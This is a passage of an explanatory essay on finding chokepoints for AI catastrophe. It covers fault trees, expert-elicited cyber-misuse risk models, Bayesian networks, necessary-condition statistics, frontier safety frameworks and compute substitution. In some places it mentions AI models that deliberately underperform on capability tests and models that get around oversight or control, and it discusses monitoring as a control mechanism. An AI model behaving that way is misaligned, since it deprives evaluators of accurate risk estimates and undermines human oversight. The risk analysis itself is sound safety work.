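6. Combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and records the resulting risk.

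For deliberate misuse, the model in the second step multiplies four factors:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The fifth step takes the most work. The experts imagine an AI that can reliably solve a given benchmark task but nothing harder, and then judge, for example, how likely a criminal group using that AI would be to develop a certain kind of malware. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The experts discuss and revise their answers, and the modellers combine the results. One risk model can take the experts up to a month of part-time work.

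Murray and colleagues also tested whether expert reviewers examine figures critically. They gave one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, three of which had false figures and false reasons, and the expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and spotting a planted error in today's figures is easier than predicting what a future AI will change.

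Modellers can add a "leak" to a gate, a small probability that the outcome happens by some route not in the model. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they have probably not included every route, but set the leak to zero for simplicity. This matters a good deal in a search for chokepoints. In the five-event example, if there were an independent 0.01 chance of a catastrophe by some other route, preventing S would remove 93 per cent of the risk instead of all of it.

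### Nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It splits each attack into tactics, such as gaining entry to a network and moving through it, and assumes that every tactic in a scenario is necessary for success. Under that assumption, each tactic is a possible chokepoint for its scenario. The model can help show which tactic is most worth blocking, but it provides no evidence that attackers need that tactic.

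They handled dependence between tactics by asking the experts for the chance that each tactic succeeds given that the previous one has. The same method gives the right answer for the shared AI model above. If S has occurred, the chance of D is 0.69 rather than 0.5, so the chance of both is 0.4 × 0.69, or about 0.275. The method works only if the experts adjust their answers to the condition.

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom estimated the effect of AI in one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. With just ten factors and five levels of AI ability, a full set is 50 estimates per expert. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different cybersecurity specialists.

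In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 raised the expected damage above the level without AI. The two exceptions were espionage and ransomware against large companies. One explanation, from the simulated experts, is that AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues also found that the language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those for the risk without AI, which lowered the average by removing the small chance of very large values.

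None of the four factors accounted for most of the increase across all the scenarios. A factor that mattered a great deal in one could be insignificant in another. A defender therefore can't apply the ranking for one kind of attack to another, even within cybersecurity.

For the ransomware scenario, the researchers could compare experts simulated by a language model with human experts. Their probability estimates differed by less than 6 per cent on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. Errors like these compound when the factors are multiplied. If the estimates of attackers, attempts and damage were each 70 per cent too low, their product would be 97 per cent too low. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger than the simulated ones, sometimes more than ten times as large.

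Some of the human answers were also odd. One expert estimated that a factor would be three times lower with AI than without it, apparently because they overlooked the starting figure. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, but think the results can help set priorities.

Those priorities can cover only what is in the model. The nine models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, which amounts to giving S a probability of 1, and they leave out new defences. So they can't show whether better safeguards would be worth more than, for example, better network security. They also rely on just two cybersecurity benchmarks as indicators. In the discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a LessWrong post about this work, one of the modellers said this was probably the main weakness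 of the approach. Some experts had complained that the task they were given had little to do with the step they were estimating.

### Bayesian networks

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose putting more of the surrounding system into one model. They recommend using a Bayesian network to estimate whether an AI system has pushed a threat past a level that society should not tolerate. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each variable has a set of possible states, and arrows show which variables influence which. Each variable has a table that gives the probabilities of its states for every combination of states of the variables that point to it.

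In the example with the shared AI model, M would have arrows to S and D. If investigators learned that the safeguards had failed, the network would raise the probability of M from 0.2 to 0.5, and that of D from 0.5 to 0.69. Jackson and colleagues prefer networks to fault trees mainly because of this updating. They consider the fixed structure of fault trees poorly suited to monitoring AI systems that keep changing. The six-step method partly overlaps with this approach, because Murray and colleagues also use Bayesian networks, with pieces of fault trees inside them.

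A network can also combine expert opinion with data. Modellers can treat an expert's estimate as if it came from imaginary observations, using more of them when the expert is more confident. Suppose an expert thinks safeguards fail 40 per cent of the time, and the modellers give this estimate the weight of ten tests, four of them failures. If twenty real tests then produce two failures, the combined estimate is 6 out of 30, or 20 per cent.

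An analyst can vary one input at a time to see which has the most effect on the final risk. This sensitivity analysis serves much the same purpose as Birnbaum importance, and it also works for variables with more than two states, such as an attacker's skill level.

A Bayesian network can require many probabilities. A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no variables pointing to it needs 1,024, one for each combination of their values. Jackson and colleagues warn that data on AI-enabled attacks are often unavailable, that experts disagree about threats nobody has yet seen, and that the security industry may exaggerate threats in its reports to increase demand for its products. A network also goes out of date unless someone keeps adding evidence and reviewing its structure.

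### What the modellers think is missing

In 2026, members of both teams published a report (Jackson and colleagues) on the conclusions of a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They give particular attention to dependence between parameters. Five parameters form ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten parameters form 45. Most current models assume independence, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. For example, an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping the malware avoid detection.

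Estimating all the correlations may add more uncertainty than it removes, because each one is another uncertain number. Jackson and colleagues take this as an argument for models with few parameters. A sensible compromise would be to look first for dependence between events that must happen together, like S and D, since that is where a common cause raises the risk.

Most models are also static. They describe one likely line of attack against one set of defences, but real attackers and defenders adjust to each other, sometimes within hours. Modellers could include these reactions, which would require still more parameters, or replace their models frequently. Participants worried that the field has too few resources to keep up.

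Many of the estimates may be lower bounds, because modellers can cover only some possible scenarios. A lower bound can still help compare interventions, but it is much less useful to a regulator deciding whether an AI system is safe enough, because the omitted scenarios might account for most of the risk.

Validation is the hardest problem. Insurers can check a flood model against records of floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe haven't happened. Participants suggested partial checks. Modellers can test whether the most important factors stay in the same order when different experts supply the numbers, but this shows only that a model is stable, and a wrong model can be stable too. They can also run experiments on single steps, such as measuring how much AI helps novices complete a hacking task. This gives evidence of whether the model is right, but only about the step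 tested.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may not need an accurate total. Two models might give very different estimates of the expected damage and still rank intervention A above B, and B above C. In the five-event example, for instance, if S and D were each ten times less likely, the risk would fall from 0.144 to 0.00144, but preventing C, W or E would still remove 39, 17 or 10 per cent of it. In 1975, Lambert similarly showed how engineers could choose upgrades from relative failure rates without knowing the absolute ones.

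Errors that affect all the candidates alike don't change their order, but other errors can. Suppose AI is much better at hacking than it appears in tests, so the probability of obtaining someone else's model is 0.7 instead of 0.3. Preventing W would then remove 32 per cent of the risk and preventing C only 14 per cent, reversing their order.

Several models could make this mistake together. Murray and colleagues point out that their risk models all assume tests of AI ability are accurate. If testers don't try hard enough to bring out what an AI can do, or if the AI deliberately underperforms, every model that uses the results will underestimate the risk. Agreement between such models is reassuring only to the extent that they draw on different evidence.

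## Testing whether a condition is really necessary

In the five-event example, S and D each account for 100 per cent of the risk because every route on the map needs them. That figure excludes any route the analyst left off the map. Before anyone spends money on a supposed chokepoint, the analyst should look for a route that avoids it, check that it isn't just trivially necessary, and try describing it more broadly and more narrowly.

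### Describing a route without the condition

The simplest way to refute a claim of necessity is to describe a credible route to the outcome without the condition. In *Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA)*, a textbook written mainly for social scientists, Dul (2026) recommends asking both whether all imaginable cases with the outcome have the condition and whether all imaginable cases without the condition lack the outcome. The two questions are logically equivalent, but they lead people to consider different cases. Someone who starts from catastrophes will mostly go through familiar scenarios, while someone who starts from a world without the condition has to work out what a determined group would do there instead.

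Dul considers the seemingly obvious claim that attending an online meeting requires an internet connection. The claim is false for colleagues in one building who meet over a local network that has no link to the internet. A researcher could fix the claim by broadening the condition to "a digital network connection", narrowing the outcome to public online meetings, or limiting the claim's scope to exclude people on local networks. Dul finds the last option reasonable, since few theories hold everywhere.

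Someone trying to prevent a disaster has less choice. Narrowing the outcome or the scope makes the claim true by excluding the counterexamples, but a catastrophe that came by an excluded route would be just as bad. Only broadening the condition keeps that route in the analysis. Dul also lets researchers call a condition "typically" necessary when the claim has a few rare, unexplained exceptions. In prevention, an exception is a way the disaster could still happen, and the analyst has to estimate how likely it is.

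A route is credible if people or machines could carry out each step in the period under study, and if the route doesn't require the condition. It is easy to conclude wrongly that a route avoids the condition. In the five-event example, stealing a model refutes the claim that the group needs many chips, but not the claim that somebody does, because the model's builders may have needed them.

One credible route to the outcome that bypasses the condition is enough to refute the claim that the condition is necessary. Failing to find such a route is weak evidence for the claim, unless the people who looked knew the subject well and wanted to find one.

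### Trivial necessity

Oxygen is necessary for a house fire, but trivially so, because it is also present in houses that don't burn. The political scientist Gary Goertz treats this kind of triviality as a matter of degree, so a necessary condition is more trivial the closer it is to being present in every case, whether or not the outcome occurs. Dul also calls a claim trivial if the outcome almost never happens. For example, eating well throughout life may be necessary for reaching the age of 125, but hardly anyone would reach that age anyway.

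A condition may be worth blocking even if it doesn't help explain why an outcome occurred. Some archives and data centres keep the oxygen in their air at about 15 per cent instead of the usual 21. Most ordinary materials won't burn in such air, but people can still breathe it. Oxygen seems trivial only when it is treated as part of the causal field, the background conditions that everyone takes as given. For prevention, whether a condition has varied in the past matters less than whether someone could remove it without too much expense or disruption.

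The rarity of the outcome is a bigger problem for AI, because no AI catastrophe has happened. The historical record is therefore consistent with any claim that a condition is necessary for one, even the claim that the Eiffel Tower has to exist. The case for a necessary condition has to rest on an argument about how a catastrophe would come about.

### How broadly to describe it

An AI catastrophe surely requires some computation, but nobody can withhold all computation from the world. A government can withhold this year's leading chip, but a developer could use a larger number of older chips instead, so that chip isn't necessary. Other descriptions of roughly the same condition fall between these extremes.

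| Description | Is it necessary? | Could someone withhold it? |
|---|---|---|
| This year's leading chip | No | Yes, at least for a while |
| A large number of advanced chips of any make | Perhaps | In part |
| A large amount of computation on any hardware | More likely | With difficulty |
| Some computation | Yes | No |

Suppose N is a narrow description of a condition and B is a broader one, so that B holds whenever N does. If a catastrophe requires N, it also requires B. A necessary condition therefore stays necessary when it is described more broadly, and an unnecessary one may become necessary. But any action that prevents B also prevents N, while an action that prevents N may leave other forms of B in place. Broadening the description can therefore reduce the number of actions that would prevent the condition, but never increase it.

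A planner should look for the narrowest description that is still necessary. *Chapter 2 Theory*, part of an online predecessor to Dul's textbook, points out that apples are necessary for an apple pie, but neither green apples nor red apples are. Banning only green apples wouldn't stop all apple pies. Banning all fruit would, but it would be far more burdensome than banning apples and wouldn't prevent any more apple pies.

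Often the best way to narrow a condition is to set a quantity. An archive where people work must contain some oxygen, but its managers can prevent most fires by keeping the level at or below 15 per cent. A limit on computing power could work in the same way if catastrophe required more than a certain amount and inspectors could detect anyone using that much, though there may be no such amount. Even the narrowest necessary description of a condition can be too broad for anyone to control, in which case the condition isn't a chokepoint.

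Some broad descriptions cover several separate causes. On the first map of the bath, "a blocked drain" is necessary for an overflow, but either the plug or hair can block the drain. Social scientists call the plug a SUIN condition, meaning a *sufficient* but *unnecessary* part of a factor that is *insufficient* but *necessary*. Grouping causes under one name helps the planner only if one action deals with all of them. Lowering the oxygen in a room works wherever a fire might start, but pulling out the plug doesn't clear the hair.

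### Consistency scores

Where cases exist, data can supplement these thought experiments. Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), which the sociologist Charles Ragin introduced in 1987, treats conditions and outcomes as sets of cases. A condition X is necessary for an outcome Y if every case with Y also has X. The consistency score measures how nearly this holds:

consistency = (cases with both X and Y) / (cases with Y)

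Suppose 20 AI projects produced a leading model, and 19 of them had a large amount of computing power. The consistency of computing power as a necessary condition is then 19/20, or 0.95. Researchers usually ask for at least 0.9, so a social scientist might well accept that computing power is necessary. A planner should be more interested in the twentieth project because, unless it was recorded wrongly, it shows that a developer can produce a leading model without a large amount of computing power.

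Electricity would score a perfect 20/20, so researchers also calculate a score for relevance:

relevance = (cases without X) / (cases that lack X, Y or both)

If 10 of the 80 unsuccessful projects also had a large amount of computing power, then 71 of the 100 projects lacked it, and 81 lacked the computing power, the leading model or both. The relevance of computing power is then 71/81, or 0.88. Electricity's relevance is zero because no project lacked it.

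The 10 projects that had the computing power and still failed don't count against the claim. Similarly, *Chapter 5 Analysis of necessity*, a chapter on QCA, notes that the economic success of some undemocratic countries doesn't refute the idea that democracy requires a minimum of economic development.

Cases can also belong to a set partly, with scores x and y between 0 and 1. The formula then becomes:

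consistency = (sum of the smaller of x and y for each case) / (sum of y)

### Ceiling lines

Dul's own method, necessary condition analysis (NCA), is a way to find out how much of a condition a given level of the outcome requires. The researcher plots each case, with the condition along the bottom and the outcome up the side. If a high outcome requires a high level of the condition, the top left corner of the plot is empty. The researcher draws a *ceiling line* along the upper edge of the points and measures the empty area above it. The effect size is:

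d = C / S

C is the empty area above the line, and S is the area of the whole plot between the lowest and highest possible values.

Here are five invented projects, with scores from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest):

| Project | Computing power | Capability of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

In the simplest version, the ceiling line rises in steps. It stays at 0.2 until computing power reaches 0.5, then at 0.6 until computing power reaches 1. The area under the line is (0.5 × 0.2) + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.4. The whole plot has an area of 1, so C and d are both 0.6. In these data, a capability above 0.2 required computing power of at least 0.5, and a capability above 0.6 required the maximum.

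Projects 4 and 5 lie below the line and do not affect it, but a single new project above the line can change the result substantially. If a sixth project reached a capability of 0.9 with computing power of only 0.1, d would fall to 0.17. As long as the boundaries of the plot stay fixed, new cases can shrink the empty area but never enlarge it, so small samples tend to overstate necessity.

For the original five projects, the QCA formula gives 2.0/2.3, or 0.87, just below the usual cutoff. Projects 1 and 2 lower the score because their capability exceeds their computing power. This doesn't matter in NCA, so long as low computing power goes with a low ceiling on capability. A researcher could therefore reject a condition with one method and find a large effect with the other.

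### When there are no catastrophes to study

Neither method can directly test a claim about something that has never happened. With no cases of Y, the consistency score is zero divided by zero. In NCA, if every case scores zero for harm on a scale that runs up to catastrophe, the empty area fills the whole plot, so the effect size is 1 for any condition, even an irrelevant one.

The methods can help with the steps that come before a catastrophe. If a catastrophe requires M, and M requires X, then a catastrophe requires X. An analyst could argue for the first link and collect data on the second, such as what it takes to build a highly capable model. But *Chapter 2 Theory* notes that such a chain may not hold when the conditions come in degrees. In the five-project example, a catastrophe that required a capability of 0.9 would also require the maximum computing power, while one that required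 only 0.2 could happen with the minimum. Data on AI projects therefore can't show whether a catastrophe requires a lot of computing power unless someone also establishes how capable the AI would have to be.

The choice of cases can also mislead. Dion (2011) observes in *Evidência e Inferência em Estudos Comparados* that comparative case studies often select cases by their outcome. This does less harm to a test of necessity than to most other research, because any counterexample must be a case where the outcome occurred. A researcher who looked only at the 20 successful projects would still find the one that succeeded without much computing power. But they couldn't tell whether the condition was just as common among the failures, which would make it trivial.

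Selecting cases by the condition is much worse. A study of only the 29 projects with a large amount of computing power would find that all 19 successes had it. The score would be a perfect 1.0, and no result could have lowered it. Researchers can make this mistake unintentionally if they know mostly about big companies that publish their work and little about small or secret projects.

### Capability thresholds in safety frameworks

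AI developers already rely on claims of necessity when they decide what to release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the model evaluation group METR, compares the policies of twelve developers. These policies set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and need new protections. If severe harm requires a certain capability and a model lacks it, the developer can argue that the model doesn't need those protections.

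Google DeepMind (2024) announced that it would look for the minimal capabilities a model must have "to play a role in causing" severe harm. The wording has changed little in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets Critical Capability Levels at "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess". The company considers the risk from a model below every threshold acceptable because the model shouldn't have the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to such harm.

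There may be more than one minimal set of capabilities that allows harm. Suppose one path to harm requires capabilities a and b, and another requires only c. A model without capability a can't cause harm by the first path but may still do so by the second. To clear a model, evaluators have to show that it lacks at least one capability in every set, which is the same rule as for blocking sets. They can do this only for the paths that someone has foreseen.

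The published thresholds also depend on how Google DeepMind defines them. For example, a model reaches the cyberattack threshold if it helps attackers enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". It is therefore almost true by definition that a model below the threshold won't help cause severe harm. The factual question is whether the company's tests can detect when a model has crossed it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, considers the new version an improvement but finds that it still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability. The answer can also go out of date. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), an industry report from the Frontier Model Forum, notes that the ability an attacker needs keeps changing as new vulnerabilities appear and defenders patch old ones.

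The main change in version 3.1, from April 2026, is a lower tier of Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe. Less severe harm generally requires less capability, so widening the top event to include it lowers the thresholds. One of the new levels covers a model's ability to understand its situation and get around basic oversight. A model reaches this level when Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" that it could significantly undermine human control. This burden of proof is safer because uncertainty now counts as a reason for precautions.

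Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025) used a stricter test. A model reached the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, which is an essential part of a path to catastrophe. If it would not, Meta concluded that nobody could use the model to bring about the catastrophe, "because this essential part is still a barrier".

That conclusion doesn't follow if another company's model can do the same thing. If two models can each carry out the essential part, neither uniquely enables it, just as neither of the firing squad's bullets was necessary. Yet that part is no longer a barrier to anyone. Meta did have a lower risk level for models that gave significant help without enabling a whole scenario, and it would not release those until it had reduced the risk.

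In April 2026 Meta replaced this document with Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | Would the model uniquely enable a threat scenario? | Could the model substantially contribute to one? |
| Outcomes in scope | Those that existing tools can't bring about | Those that existing tools can't bring about without general-purpose AI |
| Critical level | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
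| High level | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Areas of risk | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | The same, and loss of control |

Under the new main test, a model can fail for being a significant contributing cause, even if a rival's model would have done just as well. "Uniquely enable" now appears in only one clause of the critical level, for risks that Meta can't mitigate in the planned release. The change in scope also brings in catastrophes that somebody else's AI had already made possible, which might not have counted as new under the old wording. The instructions for the two upper levels sound milder than before, though the earlier version also allowed work to resume once Meta had reduced the risk.

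A similar gap remains at Google DeepMind. When the company judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider that its own release adds little risk because other public models are equally capable and less well protected. Each developer could truthfully make this argument even if their releases together made the harm possible. Google DeepMind does acknowledge that some of its protections will benefit society only if all the relevant organisations adopt similar ones.

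Meta's new part on loss of control comes closer to a chokepoint claim than anything else in either framework. Meta reports that many routes to losing control pass through the failure of one or more of the same control mechanisms, and it concentrates on people's ability to evaluate an AI before release and their ability to monitor it in operation. "Many" leaves room for exceptions. For example, both mechanisms could work, with a company's tests revealing the danger and its monitors confirming it, and the company could still carry on for fear of losing to a competitor.

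### Three claimed root causes

One published list traces all catastrophic AI risks to three root causes:

- developers rely on deep learning, the technique behind today's leading AI systems, although nobody knows how to make it safe
- they are under pressure to make AI ever more capable
- they keep exploring new AI designs with no clear point at which to stop

The list is meant to help the public understand the risks, and it is presented with the argument that each condition enables catastrophic risks on its own. If this means that any one of them is enough, none of the three is necessary, and removing one would leave the other two. The claim that they lie behind *all* catastrophic risks is stronger, and each condition needs to be tested separately.

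Unsafe deep learning fails the first test, since deliberate misuse can work with a perfectly reliable AI. One example on the list is a deep learning system that mistakes something harmless for a nuclear attack, leading humans to order a retaliatory strike. A similar false alarm happened without deep learning in 1983, when a Soviet satellite warning system reported American missiles that didn't exist. Keeping deep learning out of nuclear warning systems may still be a good idea, and only a few governments would have to agree to it, but it would close only one route.

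Broadening a condition can bring it closer to being necessary but make it less useful for policy, as with pressure for capability. Competition between companies is fairly specific, and governments have ways to reduce it, but it isn't necessary, because a state with no rivals could also build a dangerous system. The list avoids this counterexample by including ambition and curiosity among the sources of pressure. Almost any reason for building powerful AI then counts as pressure, so the condition is close to necessary, but no policy could remove it. A planner would do better to work on competition, which contributes to several kinds of failure.

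The absence of a clear stopping point isn't strictly necessary either, because a developer could choose a clear stopping point but set it too late. Changing the condition to "no stopping point before AI becomes dangerous" would answer that objection, but only by making the claim true by definition. To turn the condition into a rule a government could enforce, someone would have to name a level of capability that inspectors can measure and show that no catastrophe is possible below it. The developers' thresholds are an attempt to name such a level. Showing that no catastrophe is possible below it would require ruling out every way a weaker model could cause one, including ways nobody has thought of.

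## Accounting for substitutes and adaptation

The tests so far ask whether a route around a condition exists today. Once somebody blocks the condition, other people have a reason to find such a route or build one. A block can fail to prevent the outcome for any of four reasons:

- Another technical route is open. In Barrett and Baum's tree, a ban on brain scanning leaves six other ways to create a seed AI.
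- Another actor can take the same route. A law that stops one country's companies doesn't bind their foreign rivals.
- Another input can do the same job within the route. A laboratory that is short of chips might hire more researchers to get better results from the ones it has.
- The block doesn't last. Smugglers, new factories or a change of government may reopen the route a few years later.

A fault tree shows parallel technical routes clearly because each has its own branch, but it can easily hide the other kinds of redundancy. The five-event tree looks the same whether one group or fifty could cause the catastrophe. A basic event such as access to many chips may hide a trade-off between several inputs. Basic events also have no dates, so blocking an event for two years counts as prevention, just as blocking it permanently does.

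The remedies differ too. If a ban covers every technical route but only one country's companies, more countries need to sign it, and better engineering won't help.

### Substitution by degrees

An AND gate implies that no amount of one input can make up for a lack of the other, while an OR gate implies that either input is enough alone. Many real inputs fall in between. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If computing power becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to labour, a cost-minimising company raises its ratio of computing power to labour by about σ per cent.

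The constant-elasticity production function turns this into a formula for output:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here F is effective research effort, K is computing power, L is research labour, and γ is a weight between 0 and 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1−γ).

Setting K to zero shows whether research can do without computing power:

- If σ is above 1, the term with K disappears but the term with L remains, so output is still positive.
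- If σ equals 1, output is a product in which one factor is zero, so output is zero.
- If σ is below 1, the exponent on K is negative, and the term with K grows without limit as K shrinks. The outer exponent is also negative, which turns that growth into an output of zero.

An input is therefore indispensable when σ is at most 1 and dispensable when σ is above 1.

Controls rarely reduce an input to zero, so a planner also needs to know the effect of a partial cut. Suppose the two inputs have equal weight and both start at 1, so output is also 1.

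| σ | Output with no computing power | Labour needed to make up for a 99% cut in computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | No amount is enough |
| 1 | None | 100 times as much |
| 2 | 25% of the original | About 3.6 times as much |

At σ = 1, computing power is necessary, but enough extra labour can make up for any partial cut. A partial cut caps output only if σ is below 1. With σ = 0.5, removing 99 per cent of the computing power limits output to 2 per cent of the original, however many researchers the laboratory hires.

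An indispensable input can still be a weak chokepoint, because the ceiling it sets on output may be too high to matter. One example in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* corresponds to a σ of about 0.83. With a fixed supply of computing power, unlimited research labour could then speed up progress in AI software by at most about 30 times. With equal weights, the same formula implies that unlimited labour could restore the original output unless a government removed more than about 97 per cent of the computing power.

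### Can research labour replace computing power?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI research. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do AI research could set off runaway progress through better software alone, with hardware fixed. If σ is below 1, computing power limits the research effort, and runaway progress would require ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. A cap on research computing might therefore prevent this scenario. If σ is above 1, AI labour could keep replacing computing power, and runaway progress might happen despite the cap.

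They assembled data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024, which gave 27 observations. They then estimated how far companies shifted from staff to computing power as wages rose relative to its price. They did this in two ways:

- Measuring raw computing power gave a σ of 2.58, so labour and computing power look like good substitutes.
- Measuring the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

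The two results come from the same companies and years, but one uses the price of computation and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies bought so much more of it that wages became a smaller share of their spending, as happens when one input can replace the other. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Measured this way, companies spent a growing share on something that was becoming relatively more expensive, as buyers do when they can't easily replace it.

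The right unit depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale are roughly those that take the most computing power to find and validate. This favours the second estimate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence mixed, because it is unclear whether experiments have to grow with the largest training runs.

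Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This in effect holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) instead cites an estimate that OpenAI's experiments that year used nine times as much computing power as its final training runs. The size of the ratio wouldn't affect σ if it had stayed constant, but a large change over the years would undermine both results.

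Whitfill and Wu both co-wrote that 2026 paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive and lists no later estimate of σ. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes a σ below 1 for how research tasks combine, and it leaves bottlenecks in experimental computing to future work.

Ho and Whitfill argued in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that experiments could provide better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power. This would be expensive, so they also suggest replacing human labour with AI labour. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

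For now, a planner should check whether a proposed cap would be worthwhile under each estimate. A total ban requires even more caution. The leading companies have all used large amounts of computing power, so their records can't show how well researchers would manage with almost none. Any answer therefore relies on the formula's assumption that σ stays the same at every level of computing power.

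### Adaptation in the five-event example

With every other probability unchanged, removing the group's access to many chips (C) cut the risk by 39 per cent, from 0.144 to 0.088. But suppose the loss of chips leads groups to work harder on efficient methods and on obtaining other people's models. E rises from 0.2 to 0.35 and W from 0.3 to 0.45:

P(E or W) = 1 − (0.65 × 0.55) = 0.6425

P(T) = 0.6425 × 0.4 × 0.5 ≈ 0.129

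The risk falls by only 11 per cent, so adaptation has cancelled nearly three-quarters of the expected benefit. If E rose to 0.4 and W to about 0.53, blocking C would not reduce the risk.

To estimate the benefit of a block, the modellers therefore have to ask experts how likely a group would be to have efficient methods several years after losing its chips, not just how likely it is to have them today.

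Adaptation also changes the value of other measures. If better security kept W at 0.3 while E rose to 0.35, blocking C would reduce the risk by 24 per cent instead of 11. In this example, the security more than doubles the benefit of the chip controls, even though it may look like a failure because W hasn't fallen.

Preventing S, the failure of the safeguards, would still reduce the risk to zero no matter how much E and W rose. But people might respond by looking for a route that isn't on the map or for new ways around the safeguards.

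Some adaptations outlast the block that prompted them. Suppose the government lifts its controls after ten years and C returns to 0.5, but the efficient methods and the skill at stealing models remain. The risk over the following decade is then about 0.164, 14 per cent higher than if E and W had never risen. A temporary block can still be worthwhile, but only if it brings a lasting benefit, such as better safeguards developed in the meantime.

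### Restraint when somebody else would proceed

A developer may argue that holding back is pointless because a rival will build the same system anyway. Google DeepMind's framework allows a mild version of this argument.

Suppose developers A and B could each build the dangerous system. Neither developer is necessary for the catastrophe, so A can't guarantee that stopping alone would prevent it. But A's restraint could still make the catastrophe less likely or delay it, and would be pointless only if it did neither.

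Delay is the easier of these to show. If A would finish in five years and B in seven, A's restraint gains two years. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that researchers find adequate safeguards or governments agree on limits. Two extra years would then add up to almost a 10 per cent chance of avoiding the catastrophe. If nobody uses those years to work on safeguards or limits, the delay only postpones the catastrophe.

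A's restraint can also lower the probability of catastrophe if each system carries its own risk. If five developers each build a system with an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 41 per cent. If one holds back, it falls to 34 per cent. The argument that restraint is pointless is stronger when the danger comes from the technology existing at all, because a fifth system then adds no risk beyond that created by the other four.

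B might also react to A's withdrawal by slowing down, because it no longer fears losing a race, or by hiring A's staff and taking over its customers. A might also be the more careful developer. If whoever finishes first determines the outcome, and the risk is 5 per cent with A and 10 per cent with B, A's withdrawal doubles the risk. This is a better argument for proceeding than the claim that restraint makes no difference, but it requires evidence that A is safer, since several rivals can each believe they are the safest and most of them must be wrong.

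The prediction that somebody else will proceed also needs evidence. In Discover's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, a technology ethicist at UMass Boston calls the inevitability argument misleading and the latest version of the belief that innovations are unstoppable once people start working on them. Someone who makes the argument should be able to name the rival and explain how, and by when, it would get the money, staff and chips.

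The prediction can also be partly self-fulfilling. If developers A and B each proceed because they expect the other to, each may be right that holding back alone would not have prevented the outcome. But together they are a blocking set, so an agreement between them to hold back would have prevented it. A developer in this position has a reason to offer to hold back if its rivals do the same.

### Would another trigger have started the First World War?

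Historians face a similar problem when they ask whether a war would have happened anyway. In June 1914 an assassin in Sarajevo killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and within weeks most of Europe's great powers were at war. One view is that tensions in Europe were already so high that some other event would have started the war. McGeorge Bundy, an American national security adviser, thought of triggers in this way during the Vietnam War. The United States used an attack on an American barracks at Pleiku as a pretext for bombing North Vietnam, and Bundy later compared such attacks to streetcars, because another would always come along.

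Richard Ned Lebow disputes this view of 1914 in a chapter of *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies*, edited by Goertz and Levy (2005). Lebow lists six effects of the assassination that were probably all necessary for the decisions that led to war. The assassination challenged Austria-Hungary in a way its leaders felt they had to answer, outraged the Austrian and German emperors, and removed Franz Ferdinand, who had been the main advocate for peace in Vienna. It may also have made the German chancellor, Bethmann-Hollweg, willing to risk war. It helped him win over Germany's socialists, and it let German leaders move towards war in small steps while blaming others.

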